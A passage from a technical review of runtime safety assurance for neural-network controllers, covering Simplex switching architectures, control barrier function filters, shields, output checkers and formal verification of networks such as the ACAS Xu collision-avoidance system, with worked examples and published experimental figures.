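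The second system was a rover that could travel at about 3 m/s down a corridor about 2 metres wide. Its monitor measured distances by lidar and divided them into three zones. As an obstacle came closer, the backup limited the speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue. Nesti and colleagues chose the zones by experiment because the wheels slipped too much for a simple braking formula. The rover stopped in time when they drove it at a wall at nearly full speed. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands to as much as 2 m/s. The backup limited the speed near the walls, and the rover finished the course.

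The side zones gave less protection than the front ones. Larger side zones would have stopped the rover constantly in such a narrow corridor, so Nesti and colleagues kept these zones small and relied on the network's output being limited to 1 m/s. The simulated attack removed that limit. The rover did not crash, but one successful run is little evidence that the side zones would work at 2 m/s.

### A recoverable set that changes with the situation

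One way to lose less performance is to calculate several recoverable sets and use those that fit the situation. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) did this for a wheeled robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. Whether the backup can bring the robot back depends on how sharply and in which direction the path bends. They divided the possible curvatures into narrow bands and calculated a set for each, which took a laptop about 100 minutes per backup controller. During operation, the monitor estimates which curvatures the robot will meet while recovering, and accepts a state only if it is in the sets for all of them.

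The robot had two backups. One drove at 1 m/s and could recover from more states, and the other drove at 1.5 m/s and usually recovered sooner. The monitor could start a recovery with the slower backup and switch to the faster one later. Jäger and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with each backup alone and another 1,000 with both, reversing the main controller's steering for three seconds in every run. The robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from the path. With both backups available, the monitor intervened at an average of 0.44 metres from the path, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres for the single backups, so the main controller could stray a few centimetres further before a backup took over.

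These simulations used the same equations as the safety calculation. Jäger and colleagues then used a more realistic simulator with wheel slip and sensor noise, and finally the physical robot. The table gives the largest deviation from the path in any arrangement, grouped by how far ahead the monitor predicted.

| Prediction | Realistic simulation, single backups | Physical robot, including both backups together |
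|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds (one step) | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

Predicting one step ahead was enough in theory but failed badly in practice. With a half-second prediction, the physical robot still broke the 1-metre limit three times, all while using the two backups together. With a 0.75-second prediction, it stayed within the limit through 70 interventions.

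Jäger and colleagues also tested a neural network that had learned from a person driving the robot. With the prediction set to 0.6 seconds, they made three runs on an outdoor track. Apart from interventions at the start and end, which they attribute to breaks in the path data, the monitor intervened once per run for about a second, and the robot stayed within 0.41 metres. The monitor's calculations took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at most, within the 50 available.

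The method is fast enough to use, but its safety proof covers only an idealised robot. The margin that made the real robot safe came from experiments. By the statistical rule used earlier for testing, 70 successes in a row can support a claimed failure probability no lower than about 4%. That is in the SIL 1 range, but the estimate holds only if the injected faults resemble those that would occur in service. Jäger and colleagues suggest including wheel slip and actuator delay in the safety calculation, which would replace the tuned margin with a proven one.

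### Neural Simplex: retraining after interventions

Interventions also become rarer if the network improves. In Neural Simplex, Phan and colleagues use each intervention to train the network. When the monitor rejects a command, the training program records it with a large penalty. While the backup is in control, the network continues to propose commands, and a simulation works out what each would have done. The training program uses the penalty and the simulated results to adjust the network before the switch returns control to it.

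Their simulated rover made 10,000 trips, and the monitor intervened in 456 of them, which led to about 71,000 updates. They then tested the network without the backup on 1,000 trips. Retraining reduced the number of trips with an unrecoverable command from 100 to 8 and raised the number that reached the target from 865 to 970. The number of trips that ran out of time rose at first, from 35 before retraining to 49 after 20,000 updates.

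The training method made a large difference in a separate pendulum experiment. When Phan and colleagues replaced each bad command with the backup's command and trained on the replacement, the network issued an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 tests. When they instead penalised the bad command itself, the network issued none. A likely reason is that a network trained only on corrected commands gets no information about which of its own commands are bad. The later paper *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) still prefers retraining on the backup's commands while the backup is in control, because this does not require a simulation.

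The Simplex safety argument still holds if the network is retrained during operation, because it already assumes the network could do anything. But such retraining invalidates earlier measurements of how often the backup takes over, and TR 5469 rules it out for a network that can affect the safety function. A designer can keep most of the benefit by recording the backup's interventions, retraining the network offline and testing the new version before installing it.

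### Black-Box Simplex: checking a plan at each step

For some systems nobody can verify a backup controller in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement by verifying individual plans. At each step:

1. The network proposes a command.
2. An unverified backup controller adds further commands, producing a plan that begins with the network's command and is meant to end in a permanently safe condition, such as standing still.
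3. The monitor simulates the whole plan.
4. If the plan is safe, the monitor stores it and carries out the first command. If it is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the monitor carries out the next command in the last plan that passed.

The system therefore always has a safe plan available, provided that it starts with one and the monitor's check is correct. Both controllers can be faulty without causing an accident.

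Mehmood and colleagues tested this on simulated F-16 aircraft flying towards the centre of a circle. The backup used neural networks derived from a collision avoidance system designed mainly for two aircraft. With three aircraft, those networks alone let two pass within 175 feet of each other. Black-Box Simplex kept them 1,602 feet apart, above the required 1,500. With 15 aircraft, the closest distance was 1,500.5 feet. Black-Box Simplex also interfered less. In a test with four aircraft, the original system was safe but forced them 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex let them come within 1,600 feet of each other.

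The check takes computing time and depends heavily on the simulation. The program simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, so one processor at that speed would need about 16 seconds to simulate a one-minute plan for 15 aircraft, but the aircraft chose new commands every two seconds. A late check is safe, but if every check is late, the network never gets control. The aircraft tests also assumed that the simulation was exact and that all the aircraft took part in the same plan. A separation of 1,500.5 feet leaves no room for a gust of wind, unless the designers include wind in the check or require a larger separation. Mehmood and colleagues did allow for sensor noise and disturbances, using seven simpler robots, and the extra calculation took about 2 milliseconds.

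### What ASTM F3269 asks of each part

The standards body ASTM International published F3269, a standard practice for this kind of design, for unmanned aircraft in 2017 and extended it to aircraft systems in general in 2021. F3269 calls the untrusted component the "complex function", which may be a neural network or any other software too complicated to assure by the usual methods.

| Part | What the practice asks of it |
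|---|---|
| Complex function | It may have less assurance than its hazards would normally demand, because the other parts limit its effects |
| Input manager | It gives the monitor and the recovery function data that they can rely on |
| Safety monitor | It detects an approaching violation of a defined limit early enough for recovery to succeed |
| Switch | It passes on the complex function's commands until the monitor triggers, then those of a recovery function |
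| Recovery function | It returns the aircraft to safe conditions or ends the flight safely, for example by landing |

Developers have to assure every part except the complex function to the level the hazard requires. They also have to work out the limits for their own aircraft by finding the recoverable set and the delays. They can check the result against Sha's requirements for the simple component: faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt it, it must run on time, and it must work correctly under all the faults the designers have assumed.

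### How a handover can fail

**The switch comes too late.** Designers can easily overlook part of the delay, such as the time for a sensor reading to arrive or for brake pressure to build. In the braking example, a delay of 0.5 seconds instead of 0.3 would raise the required distance from 15.5 to 19.1 metres. Engineers therefore have to measure the worst delay from sensor to brake on the real equipment, as well as the monitor program's running time.

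**The monitor has the wrong state.** If a faulty sensor reports 8 m/s when the vehicle is moving at 10, the monitor will hand over control too late, at about 11 metres. The backup may use the same sensor and also brake too gently, which is a common-cause failure. Nesti and colleagues recommend a fault detector for the lidar but did not build one. Jäger and colleagues found that estimating the path's curvature from many points smoothed out noise but could miss a sharp bend, while using few points caused spurious interventions.

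The problem is harder if a network estimates the state. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose models to interpret their surroundings. They warn that perception errors carry over into the description of the world that later components use. Even a perfect recoverable set can't protect a pedestrian missing from that description, so guarding against perception errors requires other methods.

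**The backup has stopped working unnoticed.** A good network may not need the backup for months, during which a valve can seize or a battery run down. If a hidden fault occurs at a constant rate λ and engineers test the backup every T hours, the chance that it is broken when needed averages about λT/2. With one such fault per 100,000 hours, that chance is about 4.4% with yearly tests and 0.08% with weekly tests. Regular testing becomes more important as the network improves, because the backup is needed less often. In another experiment by Phan and colleagues, with a simulated artificial pancreas, the monitor intervened in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. Letting the backup control the system briefly at scheduled times would reveal many such faults, but would reduce performance somewhat.

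**The backup may take over in a state it cannot recover from.** For example, the artificial pancreas's backup can turn off the insulin pump but cannot remove insulin already delivered, so the monitor has to reject an excessive dose before the pump delivers it. A disturbance can also push a system out of the recoverable set even if the network makes no error. Someone could shove the pendulum so hard that neither controller could recover it.

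Damage can shrink the recoverable set. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure may change how a system moves, so that a backup designed for the intact system no longer works. If an aircraft loses part of a control surface, the monitor may still be comparing its state with the set for an undamaged aircraft. Designers have to calculate the set with such damage included, detect the damage and switch to a suitable backup, or provide a separate last resort such as a parachute.

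## Correcting unsafe commands before they act

A *safety filter* changes an unsafe command from the network to a similar safe one and leaves the network in control. If a delivery robot's network commands a sensible route but too high a speed near a wall, the filter can lower the speed and keep the route. A backup controller would take over the whole task, even though only the speed was unsafe.

### Fixed limits on values and rates

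The simplest filter is a fixed limit. If a command u must stay between u_min and u_max, the filter sends min(u_max, max(u_min, u)) to the motor. This changes u only if it is outside the range, replacing it with the nearest limit. A rate limit applies the same rule to the change from one command to the next. With a limit of 2 m/s² and a new speed command every 0.1 seconds, each command can differ from the last by at most 0.2 m/s.

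These limits take only a few lines of code, which engineers can verify completely, and they work whatever the network does, as long as nothing can bypass them. The simulated attack on the rover bypassed such a limit, so limits should be applied as close to the motor as possible. Rate limits need more care because they also lengthen emergency stops. A robot travelling at 5 m/s under the 2 m/s² limit needs 6.25 metres to stop, however good its brakes are. The designer can exempt braking from the limit, or apply the limit before any filter that may need to order a sudden stop.

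*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested a fixed limit on a modified F-16 fighter jet. The limit kept the commanded g-force between 0.2 and 4 g while the pilot pulled hard on the stick, demanding far more. The measured g-force still exceeded the limit by fractions of a g, although the paper's simplified model of the aircraft predicted no overshoot.

A fixed limit was enough for g-force because the force follows the command almost at once. For altitude, the limit has to depend on the state of the aircraft, because the same command to descend is harmless at 20,000 feet and may be fatal at 200.

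### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* sets a limit that changes with the system's state. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) defines it through a function h(x) of the state x that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in all others, so the system stays safe as long as h never drops below zero.

In the 1940s the mathematician Nagumo proved that h stays non-negative if it is never falling at the moment it equals zero. A filter based on this condition alone would do nothing until the system was at the very edge. Forbidding h to fall anywhere would be too strict, because a robot could then never approach anything. Ames and colleagues use a condition between the two:

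ḣ ≥ −α(h)

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the edge, h is allowed to fall quickly, but the allowed rate of fall shrinks as the system gets closer and reaches zero at the edge.

In many machines, a command u affects this rate in a simple way, ḣ = a(x) + b(x)u, where a and b depend only on the present state. The filter takes the network's command u_N and solves a small optimisation problem:

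minimise ‖u − u_N‖² subject to a(x) + b(x)u ≥ −α(h(x))

The corrected command is the permitted command closest to the network's, so a command that already meets the condition passes unchanged. Finding it is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly. With a single condition and no limits on the command u, a formula gives the answer directly.

### A worked example: keeping 2 metres from an obstacle

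Suppose a robot must stay at least 2 metres from an obstacle. At a distance of d metres, the remaining margin is h = d − 2. When the robot drives towards the obstacle at speed v, h falls at the rate v. With α(h) = 0.5h, the condition becomes

v ≤ 0.5(d − 2)

At 8 metres the margin is 6 metres, so the filter reduces a 5 m/s command to 3 m/s. At 4 metres the cap is 1 m/s, and at 2 metres it is zero. If the network keeps commanding 5 m/s, the robot takes about 2.2 seconds to get from 8 metres to 4 and never quite reaches 2. This assumes that the filter keeps updating the cap. If it set the speed to 3 m/s at 8 metres and then froze, the robot would cross the 2-metre line after 2 seconds.

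The factor 0.5 is the designer's choice. With a factor of 2, the robot could keep driving at 5 m/s until it was 4.5 metres from the obstacle, but it would then have to slow down at 10 m/s² instead of 2.5. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a filter with a single setting of this kind, because industrial users need to be able to tune the filter without losing the safety guarantee.

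So far the robot has been able to change its speed instantly. If the network commands acceleration instead, h = d − 2 no longer works, because accelerating now does not alter how fast the distance is shrinking at this instant. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, handle this by including the stopping distance. For a vehicle that can accelerate or brake at up to 1 m/s² and must not hit an obstacle d metres ahead, they use

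h = 2d − v²

which is zero when the vehicle needs all the remaining distance to stop. If a is the commanded acceleration, the filter's condition works out as 2v(1 + a) ≤ α(h). Take α(h) = h and a vehicle 10 metres away at 4 m/s. Then h = 4 and a can be at most −0.5, so a request for full acceleration turns into braking at half strength. As h approaches zero the condition approaches full braking, which the vehicle can always deliver. A permitted command therefore exists in every safe state.

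Finding a function with that property is usually the hardest part of the design, and it is as difficult as finding the recoverable set for a backup.

### A filter without a formula

Singletary and colleagues avoided writing such a function for their F-16. Their software simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's present state and records the smallest safety margin along the way. It then mixes the two commands:

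u = (1 − λ)u_pilot + λu_backup, with λ = e^(−βh)

Here h is the recorded margin (or zero if the margin is negative), and β sets how early the backup starts to take effect. This mixture is easier to verify than most averages of two controllers. At the edge, λ reaches 1 and the backup has complete control, so the safety proof depends only on the backup.

In one test the software had to keep the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. A human pilot, standing in for the network, tried to break through the ceiling and then the floor, and the aircraft stayed within both limits. Singletary and colleagues report success in all 14 tests, flown in September 2024. A pilot trying to break the limits is a tougher test than most networks would provide, but 14 successes in a row still can't rule out a failure probability as high as about 19%.

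### Shields for discrete choices

Some networks choose from a short list of actions, such as opening or closing a valve, so a filter can't adjust the command slightly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses a *shield* for these cases, which is in effect a table of the actions allowed in each situation. A program works out the table in advance from a safety rule and a rough model of the surroundings.

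Their example is a 100-litre hot water tank. With the valve open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in every second, and up to 1 litre a second may flow out at any time. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. Alshiekh and colleagues write this rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold over time. For example, G(level < 100) means that the level is always below 100. The program then builds the shield:

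1. It combines the rule and the model into a game with 602 states, which keep track of the water level and the recent valve settings.
2. In each turn, the surroundings determine how the water level changes and the shield chooses a valve setting.
3. The program rules out every state that breaks the rule, and every state from which the surroundings could force a breach later.
4. In each remaining state, the shield allows only the actions that are certain to lead to another remaining state.

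The finished shield prevents the valve from being opened when the tank holds more than 93 litres. This limit, which nobody wrote into the rule, follows from the three-second minimum, because a valve opened at 94 litres could let in 6 more and fill the tank. When the level gets too low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the tank holds 4 litres, enough to last three seconds with the valve closed.

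In one of their experiments, a neural network learned by trial and error to drive a simulated car clockwise around a block in a world of 480 by 480 pixels. The network chose among eight headings, and the car moved 3 pixels per step and could turn by up to 7.5 degrees. The shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall, and the program computed the shield in 2 seconds. Without the shield, the car was still crashing at the end of training. With it, the car never crashed, and the network learned faster.

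A shield's guarantee has no time limit, but it holds only while the surroundings behave as the model allows. If a new pump delivered 3 litres a second, opening a valve at 93 litres could overflow the tank. The table also grows quickly, because its size depends on the number of states in the rule multiplied by the number in the model.

### Certificates that are neural networks

For complicated systems, engineers sometimes train a neural network to serve as the barrier function. Although this puts a network inside the guard, a program can check that network mathematically, because a barrier function has an exact specification, unlike a network that recognises pedestrians. The function must be negative in every unsafe state and must satisfy the condition on ḣ. If both requirements hold everywhere, the network is a *certificate*, a proof that the system stays safe.

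The check quickly becomes too slow as networks grow. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, tested it on certificates for a simulated satellite approaching another. An existing program verified a network with two hidden layers of 8 units in 50 seconds and one with four such layers in about four minutes. For eight layers of 16 units, it had produced no result after two hours.

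One proposed method checks only the part of the certificate that the system might need soon. Every 0.1 seconds, a monitor calculates a region containing every state the satellite could reach within a chosen time horizon, given its thrust limits. If the region includes an unsafe state, the monitor checks the certificate along the reachable part of the safety boundary. The network is made of flat pieces, so the monitor can check each piece using only a set of linear inequalities. If any piece fails, the monitor raises a warning and can trigger a fail-safe.

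A passed check guarantees that the certificate is valid on the satellite's path only until the end of the horizon, so later checks have to extend the guarantee. The guarantee also requires a correct model and checks that always finish on time. Each check had 100 milliseconds available and took less than 16 on average with horizons of up to 20 seconds, but the guarantee depends on the slowest check.

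The number of violations the monitor finds depends heavily on how far ahead it looks. Henzinger and colleagues made 323 runs with a certificate they knew was faulty. Looking 4 seconds ahead, the monitor found a violation in 5 runs, and looking 20 seconds ahead it found one in 181. The 4-second result is still correct, because in most runs the satellite could not reach the faulty part in that time, but such a short horizon is useful only if the fail-safe can bring the satellite to safety within 4 seconds. The monitor does not correct commands itself, so the designer still has to provide that fail-safe.

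Wabersich and colleagues use learning to approximate the filter's optimisation when the processor is too slow to solve it exactly. Their safety guarantee applies only to the exact solution.

### Choosing between a filter and a switch

Hobbs and colleagues simulated the switch and the filter on the vehicle with the braking limit, using a main controller that always demanded full acceleration. The switch went from full acceleration to full braking. The filter eased off gradually and held the vehicle slightly further from the limit, which reduced performance a little. The designer can adjust this loss through α.

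Researchers disagree somewhat about how smooth filters are in practice. Hobbs and colleagues write that a filter's output varies smoothly, which eliminates chattering. Jäger and colleagues count chattering among the main faults of filters, because small fluctuations near the edge can turn the constraint on and off. The robot example suggests that smoothness depends on the tuning. An error of 0.1 metres in the measured distance changes the speed cap by 0.05 m/s with a factor of 0.5, but by 2 m/s with a factor of 20, at which point the filter behaves much like a switch.

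Switching usually needs less computing during operation, because a monitor with a precomputed set only has to check whether the state is inside it, while a filter with several conditions has to solve its optimisation problem at every step. That is manageable when commands affect the system in the simple way described above. Jäger and colleagues point out that for other systems it is difficult to guarantee that the solver will finish in time.

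Both approaches rely on a model of the system. A switch also needs a verified backup, while a filter with an explicit barrier function can in principle work without one. Hobbs and colleagues still recommend a backup in case the filter finds no solution. They also say that the second version of ASTM's standard allows for filters as well as switches.

A filter seems better for a machine that has to work near its limits for long periods, such as a robot arm beside a person, because a switch would hand control to the backup so often that the machine would be useless. A switch is better when the safe response is simple and the processor is small. Designers can also combine them, so that the filter makes small corrections and the backup takes over if the filter fails.

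### How a filter can fail

Sometimes the filter permits no command that the system can carry out. The robot with a factor of 2 needs to slow down at 10 m/s², which is impossible if its brakes can reach only 5 m/s². *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests that an engineer can run in advance to check whether a whole region of states is free of this problem. The tests apply only to systems with linear equations, which excludes many vehicles and robots.

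Two constraints that are each reasonable alone can also conflict. Suppose the robot is 4 metres from the obstacle, so its speed cap is 1 m/s, and a truck 3 metres behind it is approaching at 2 m/s. If the robot must keep 2 metres from the truck under the same rule, it has to drive at 1.5 m/s or more, so no speed satisfies both constraints. One remedy is to rank the constraints. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft system that deals with the most critical danger first, so it may cross the border of a no-fly zone to avoid hitting the ground. The F-16 software avoids the conflict earlier by requiring a single backup manoeuvre that satisfies all the constraints.

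If the model is wrong, the filter may permit an unsafe command. Suppose the obstacle is drifting towards the robot at 0.2 m/s, but the filter treats it as stationary. The robot ends up 1.6 metres away instead of 2, because at that distance the filter makes it reverse at 0.2 m/s, matching the drift. The error stays small because the condition on ḣ also pushes the system back when h is negative. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extends the theory to models with disturbances like this. If the designer knows the worst drift, subtracting it from the speed cap restores the full 2 metres. No such allowance helps when the sensors miss an obstacle, and missed obstacles are also the main difficulty in applying driving rules to a scene that a network has perceived.

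A filter can keep a system safe and still stop it from doing its job. If the robot's destination is directly behind the obstacle, the network keeps commanding it to go straight ahead and the filter keeps reducing its speed, so the robot gets stuck. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses this problem for controllers that would always bring the system to its target without a filter. Adding a filter can make the system stop somewhere other than the target, loop endlessly or move away without limit.

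A network that trains with a filter may come to depend on it. When a shield replaces an action during training, the training program can either penalise the network's original choice or give it the reward that the replacement earned. In the second case, nothing in training discourages unsafe actions, because the shield always replaces them with safe ones. Penalties discourage them but do not guarantee that the network will stop choosing them, and they can reduce performance. In a test with a robot on a grid, the only version that found the best route was one without penalties. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield must stay on after training in either case.

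They did not measure how often their trained networks proposed unsafe actions. A designer needs that number because each unsafe proposal is a demand on the filter, and one proposal a minute adds up to over 500,000 demands a year. Running the network in simulation with the filter switched off would show how much the system depends on the filter.

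## Verifying the network's outputs or the network itself

A safety filter has to predict how each command will affect a moving machine, so it needs a model of that machine. In some tasks, the network's output is a complete answer that a program can check directly against a list of requirements. A few networks are small enough that engineers can prove, before installing them, how they will behave over their whole range of inputs.

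### Answers that are easier to check than to find

When the solution to an engineering problem is much quicker to check than to find, as with a sudoku, a network can propose a solution, a verified checker can accept or reject it, and a slower conventional method can supply one after each rejection.

The operators of an electricity grid, for example, have to keep deciding how much power each generator should produce. Finding the cheapest workable combination is a hard problem called AC optimal power flow, and a trained network can estimate the solution quickly. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the report on an annual contest between programs that verify networks, list the constraints that an answer must meet:

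- The power flows at every junction balance.
- No transmission line carries more than its limit.
- Every generator stays between its minimum and maximum output.
- The voltages stay within their limits.

The checker only has to put the proposed values into the equations and compare the results with the limits. Suppose a town needs 100 megawatts. A cheap distant plant can supply up to 60 megawatts through its line, and an expensive local plant can supply the rest. If the network proposes 65 from the distant plant and 35 from the local one, the total is right but the line is overloaded, so the checker rejects the answer. The conventional solver then returns 60 and 40. The checker does not test whether an answer is the cheapest, so it would accept 50 and 50, which is safe but costs more than necessary.

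With this design, the network's errors affect speed more than safety. If the network and checker together take 0.02 seconds, the solver takes 10 seconds and the checker rejects 5% of answers, the average time is 0.52 seconds, but the longest wait is still just over 10 seconds. If the grid needs an answer within 5 seconds, the designer has to add another fallback, such as keeping the last accepted schedule for as long as it passes the check with current demand. Black-Box Simplex uses a similar fallback for trajectories, continuing with the last plan that passed.

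### Letting a network write code, proofs and tests

Checking is easier during development, because a check can run overnight and an engineer can look at the result. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that it does not matter how a plan, schedule, piece of software or physical design was produced if it passes conventional, assured verification tools. They also describe a loop in which a language model translates an informal requirement into a formal notation and a verification tool analyses the translation. If the tool finds a fault, the model receives the error report and tries again.

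What such a check can establish depends on what the network writes. If it writes a formal proof, a proof checker can confirm every step, so the engineer only has to make sure that the theorem is the one the project needs. If it writes code, ordinary tests cover only the inputs that someone tries, and stronger assurance requires a proof that the code meets a formal specification. If it writes test cases, a tool can measure how much of the program they exercise, but the expected results have to come from the requirements. If the network derives those results from the code instead, the code's mistakes will pass the tests.

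Aviation authorities often require developers to qualify a tool, which means showing that it is dependable enough for its purpose. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2026), wrote in a conference paper that an AI tool may not need qualification if its users verify its outputs fully and independently. If they rely on an output in safety-related work without such verification, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. Code that has only passed a few tests would not count as fully verified.

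Vibecheck, a program in the 2026 competition, illustrates the difference. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It came second of 13, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results from it in the main track. When Vibecheck reports that a network breaks a rule, it supplies an input for which this happens, and anyone can confirm the result by running the network on that input. When it reports that the network always obeys the rule, users have to trust Vibecheck, because the competition does not require a proof. Only the first kind of answer would clearly meet EASA's condition. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs for the second kind too.

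### When the specification is wrong

A checker cannot detect a missing requirement. Grid operators usually want the grid to survive the loss of any single line. If the specification leaves this out, the checker will accept a schedule in which one broken line overloads the others. Such schedules are likely to turn up, because spare capacity costs money and both the network and the conventional solver are designed to minimize cost. The fallback therefore gives no protection against this mistake. Wrong input data cause a similar problem. If the demand figures are too low, the checker will approve a schedule that fits those figures but not the actual demand.

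Bloomfield and Rushby add that a network may propose something too original for the checker to analyse. Their example is an aeroplane whose left and right sides differ, which an aerodynamic simulator may be unable to handle. The checker should therefore reject any design outside the range its developers validated it for, even though some of those designs may be good.

### Compressing the ACAS Xu tables

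The most studied case of verifying a network itself is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers modelled encounters between two aircraft as a random process and calculated the expected cost of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. They stored the costs in five tables, one for each previous advisory, each covering nearly 90 million situations. In flight, the software rounds the current situation to the nearest entry and selects the advisory with the lowest cost.

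The tables take up over 2 gigabytes, which is too much for older aircraft computers. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes a replacement of about 3 megabytes that uses 45 small networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine ranges of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has five inputs (a distance, two angles and two speeds), 300 hidden units in six layers, and about 13,000 adjustable numbers.

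*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the networks with the tables. The networks matched the tables 92% to 99% of the time in situations that required no manoeuvre, but only 57% to 70% of the time in situations that required one. An overall accuracy figure would hide this weakness, because a large part of each table requires no manoeuvre. Some of the mismatches may be harmless, such as a strong left turn in place of a weak one, but the comparison does not separate these from dangerous ones.

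### How a verifier splits and bounds the inputs

No test programme can try every combination of five continuous inputs, but a verifier works with whole ranges of inputs. For example, suppose a tiny network has one input x between −1 and 1. Its first hidden unit outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Its second outputs −x if x is negative and 0 otherwise. The network adds the two outputs, and engineers want to prove that the sum never exceeds 1.5.

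1. The verifier bounds each unit. Both outputs lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This is not enough for a proof.
2. It tries some inputs in search of a counterexample, and finds none.
3. It splits the range at 0. When x is between −1 and 0, the first unit outputs 0 and the second at most 1, so the sum is at most 1. The same holds for the other half, with the units reversed.
4. Both halves meet the requirement, so the verifier has proved it for the whole range.

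The first bound was too high because it allowed for both units reaching their maximum at once. Leading verifiers reduce this error by using sloping lines as bounds, which keep track of how each unit depends on the inputs. These verifiers then need fewer splits.

Halving the input ranges works well with five inputs, but with the 3,072 inputs of a small colour image, halving each range just once would create 2³⁰⁷² boxes. For larger networks, verifiers therefore split on the hidden units, treating each unit's "on" and "off" states as separate cases. A network with 300 units could have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of these states. Good bounds let the verifier settle most of them in large groups, but in the worst case the running time still grows exponentially with network size.

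### Ten properties of ACAS Xu

Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, an early verifier for deep networks, in 2017 and used it to check ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. One property is that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards the network's own aircraft. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

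The 2026 competition ran 186 checks of the same ten properties, testing some properties on all 45 networks and others on only one. Three programs completed every check within the limit of 116 seconds per check, and Vibecheck needed less than 6 seconds for nearly all of them. The property held in 139 checks and failed in the other 47. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) reports that 36 of the 45 networks violate at least one safety property.

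When Boniol and colleagues checked the properties on the original tables, four of the ten failed on at least one table. Two of these, properties 5 and 7, were each written for a single network, so they may not apply to every table. This explanation is less convincing for properties 1 and 2, which researchers have checked on all the networks. Either these properties do not describe what the designers wanted, or the tables contain mistakes. A verifier cannot determine which is true, so aviation experts have to examine the counterexamples.

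Two aircraft might collide even if the network has all ten properties, because avoiding a collision depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft respond. Researchers have proved collision avoidance only for simplified versions of the system.

### A hybrid of networks and tables

Engineers can avoid choosing properties to verify by treating the table as the specification and requiring the system to match it everywhere. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) describes an earlier hybrid of table and network built this way. Its developers divided the possible situations into boxes, with the table's entries at the corners. For each box, a verifier tried to prove that the network's advisories were consistent with the table's. If the proof failed, the developers kept the table entries for that box. In operation, the software looks for a stored entry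 and uses the network only if there is none.

The developers first ran fast, approximate verification, then used Reluplex and another exact solver on the boxes it left undecided. The verification covered 304,000 boxes, all with the same two aircraft speeds and no time left before the loss of vertical separation. The networks agreed with the table in about 95% to 96% of cases, so the stored entries took up only 39 to 162 kilobytes.

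Published figures for the total memory differ. Christensen and colleagues give 122 to 218 megabytes for the networks, while Boniol and colleagues put the whole hybrid at about 65 megabytes, compared with 944 for one full table. Either would save a lot of memory, but neither figure shows how much a complete system would save, because the developers verified only a small part of the table.

Christensen and colleagues built a new hybrid for simplified, open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical systems. They ran the networks on every table entry and stored the correct advisory wherever a network was wrong. There were 53,792 entries for each of the 40 horizontal networks and about 4 million for each of the nine vertical ones. The training data contained every entry, so the networks did not have to generalise. A worse network would require more stored corrections but would not make the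 system less accurate. In the best designs, the networks got at least 97% of entries right. The hybrid was almost 1,000 times smaller than the original horizontal tables and more than 10 times smaller than the vertical ones.

This check covers only the table's grid points, and between two of them the network could give an advisory that matches neither. Rounding each situation to the nearest grid point before it reaches the network solves this, and ACAS Xu already does the same with its tables. Scale is also a problem, because the full ACAS specifications cover up to 10,000 times as many situations as the simplified tables.

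Boniol and colleagues converted each table into a binary decision diagram instead of a network. A binary decision diagram is a branching series of yes-or-no questions in which identical branches are merged. The diagrams reproduce every advisory exactly and take up 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes per table. On a desktop computer they were also faster than the networks, averaging 0.45 microseconds per advisory compared with 1.58. The diagrams leave out the scores of the other advisories, which ACAS Xu needs when it faces several aircraft at once. But for a single intruder they seem a better choice than either the networks or the hybrid, which supports the nuclear regulators' advice to use the simplest suitable technology.

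### How large a network can be verified

α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions (94%) in the main track. Each question was whether one property held for one network. The table shows its results on some of the tasks.

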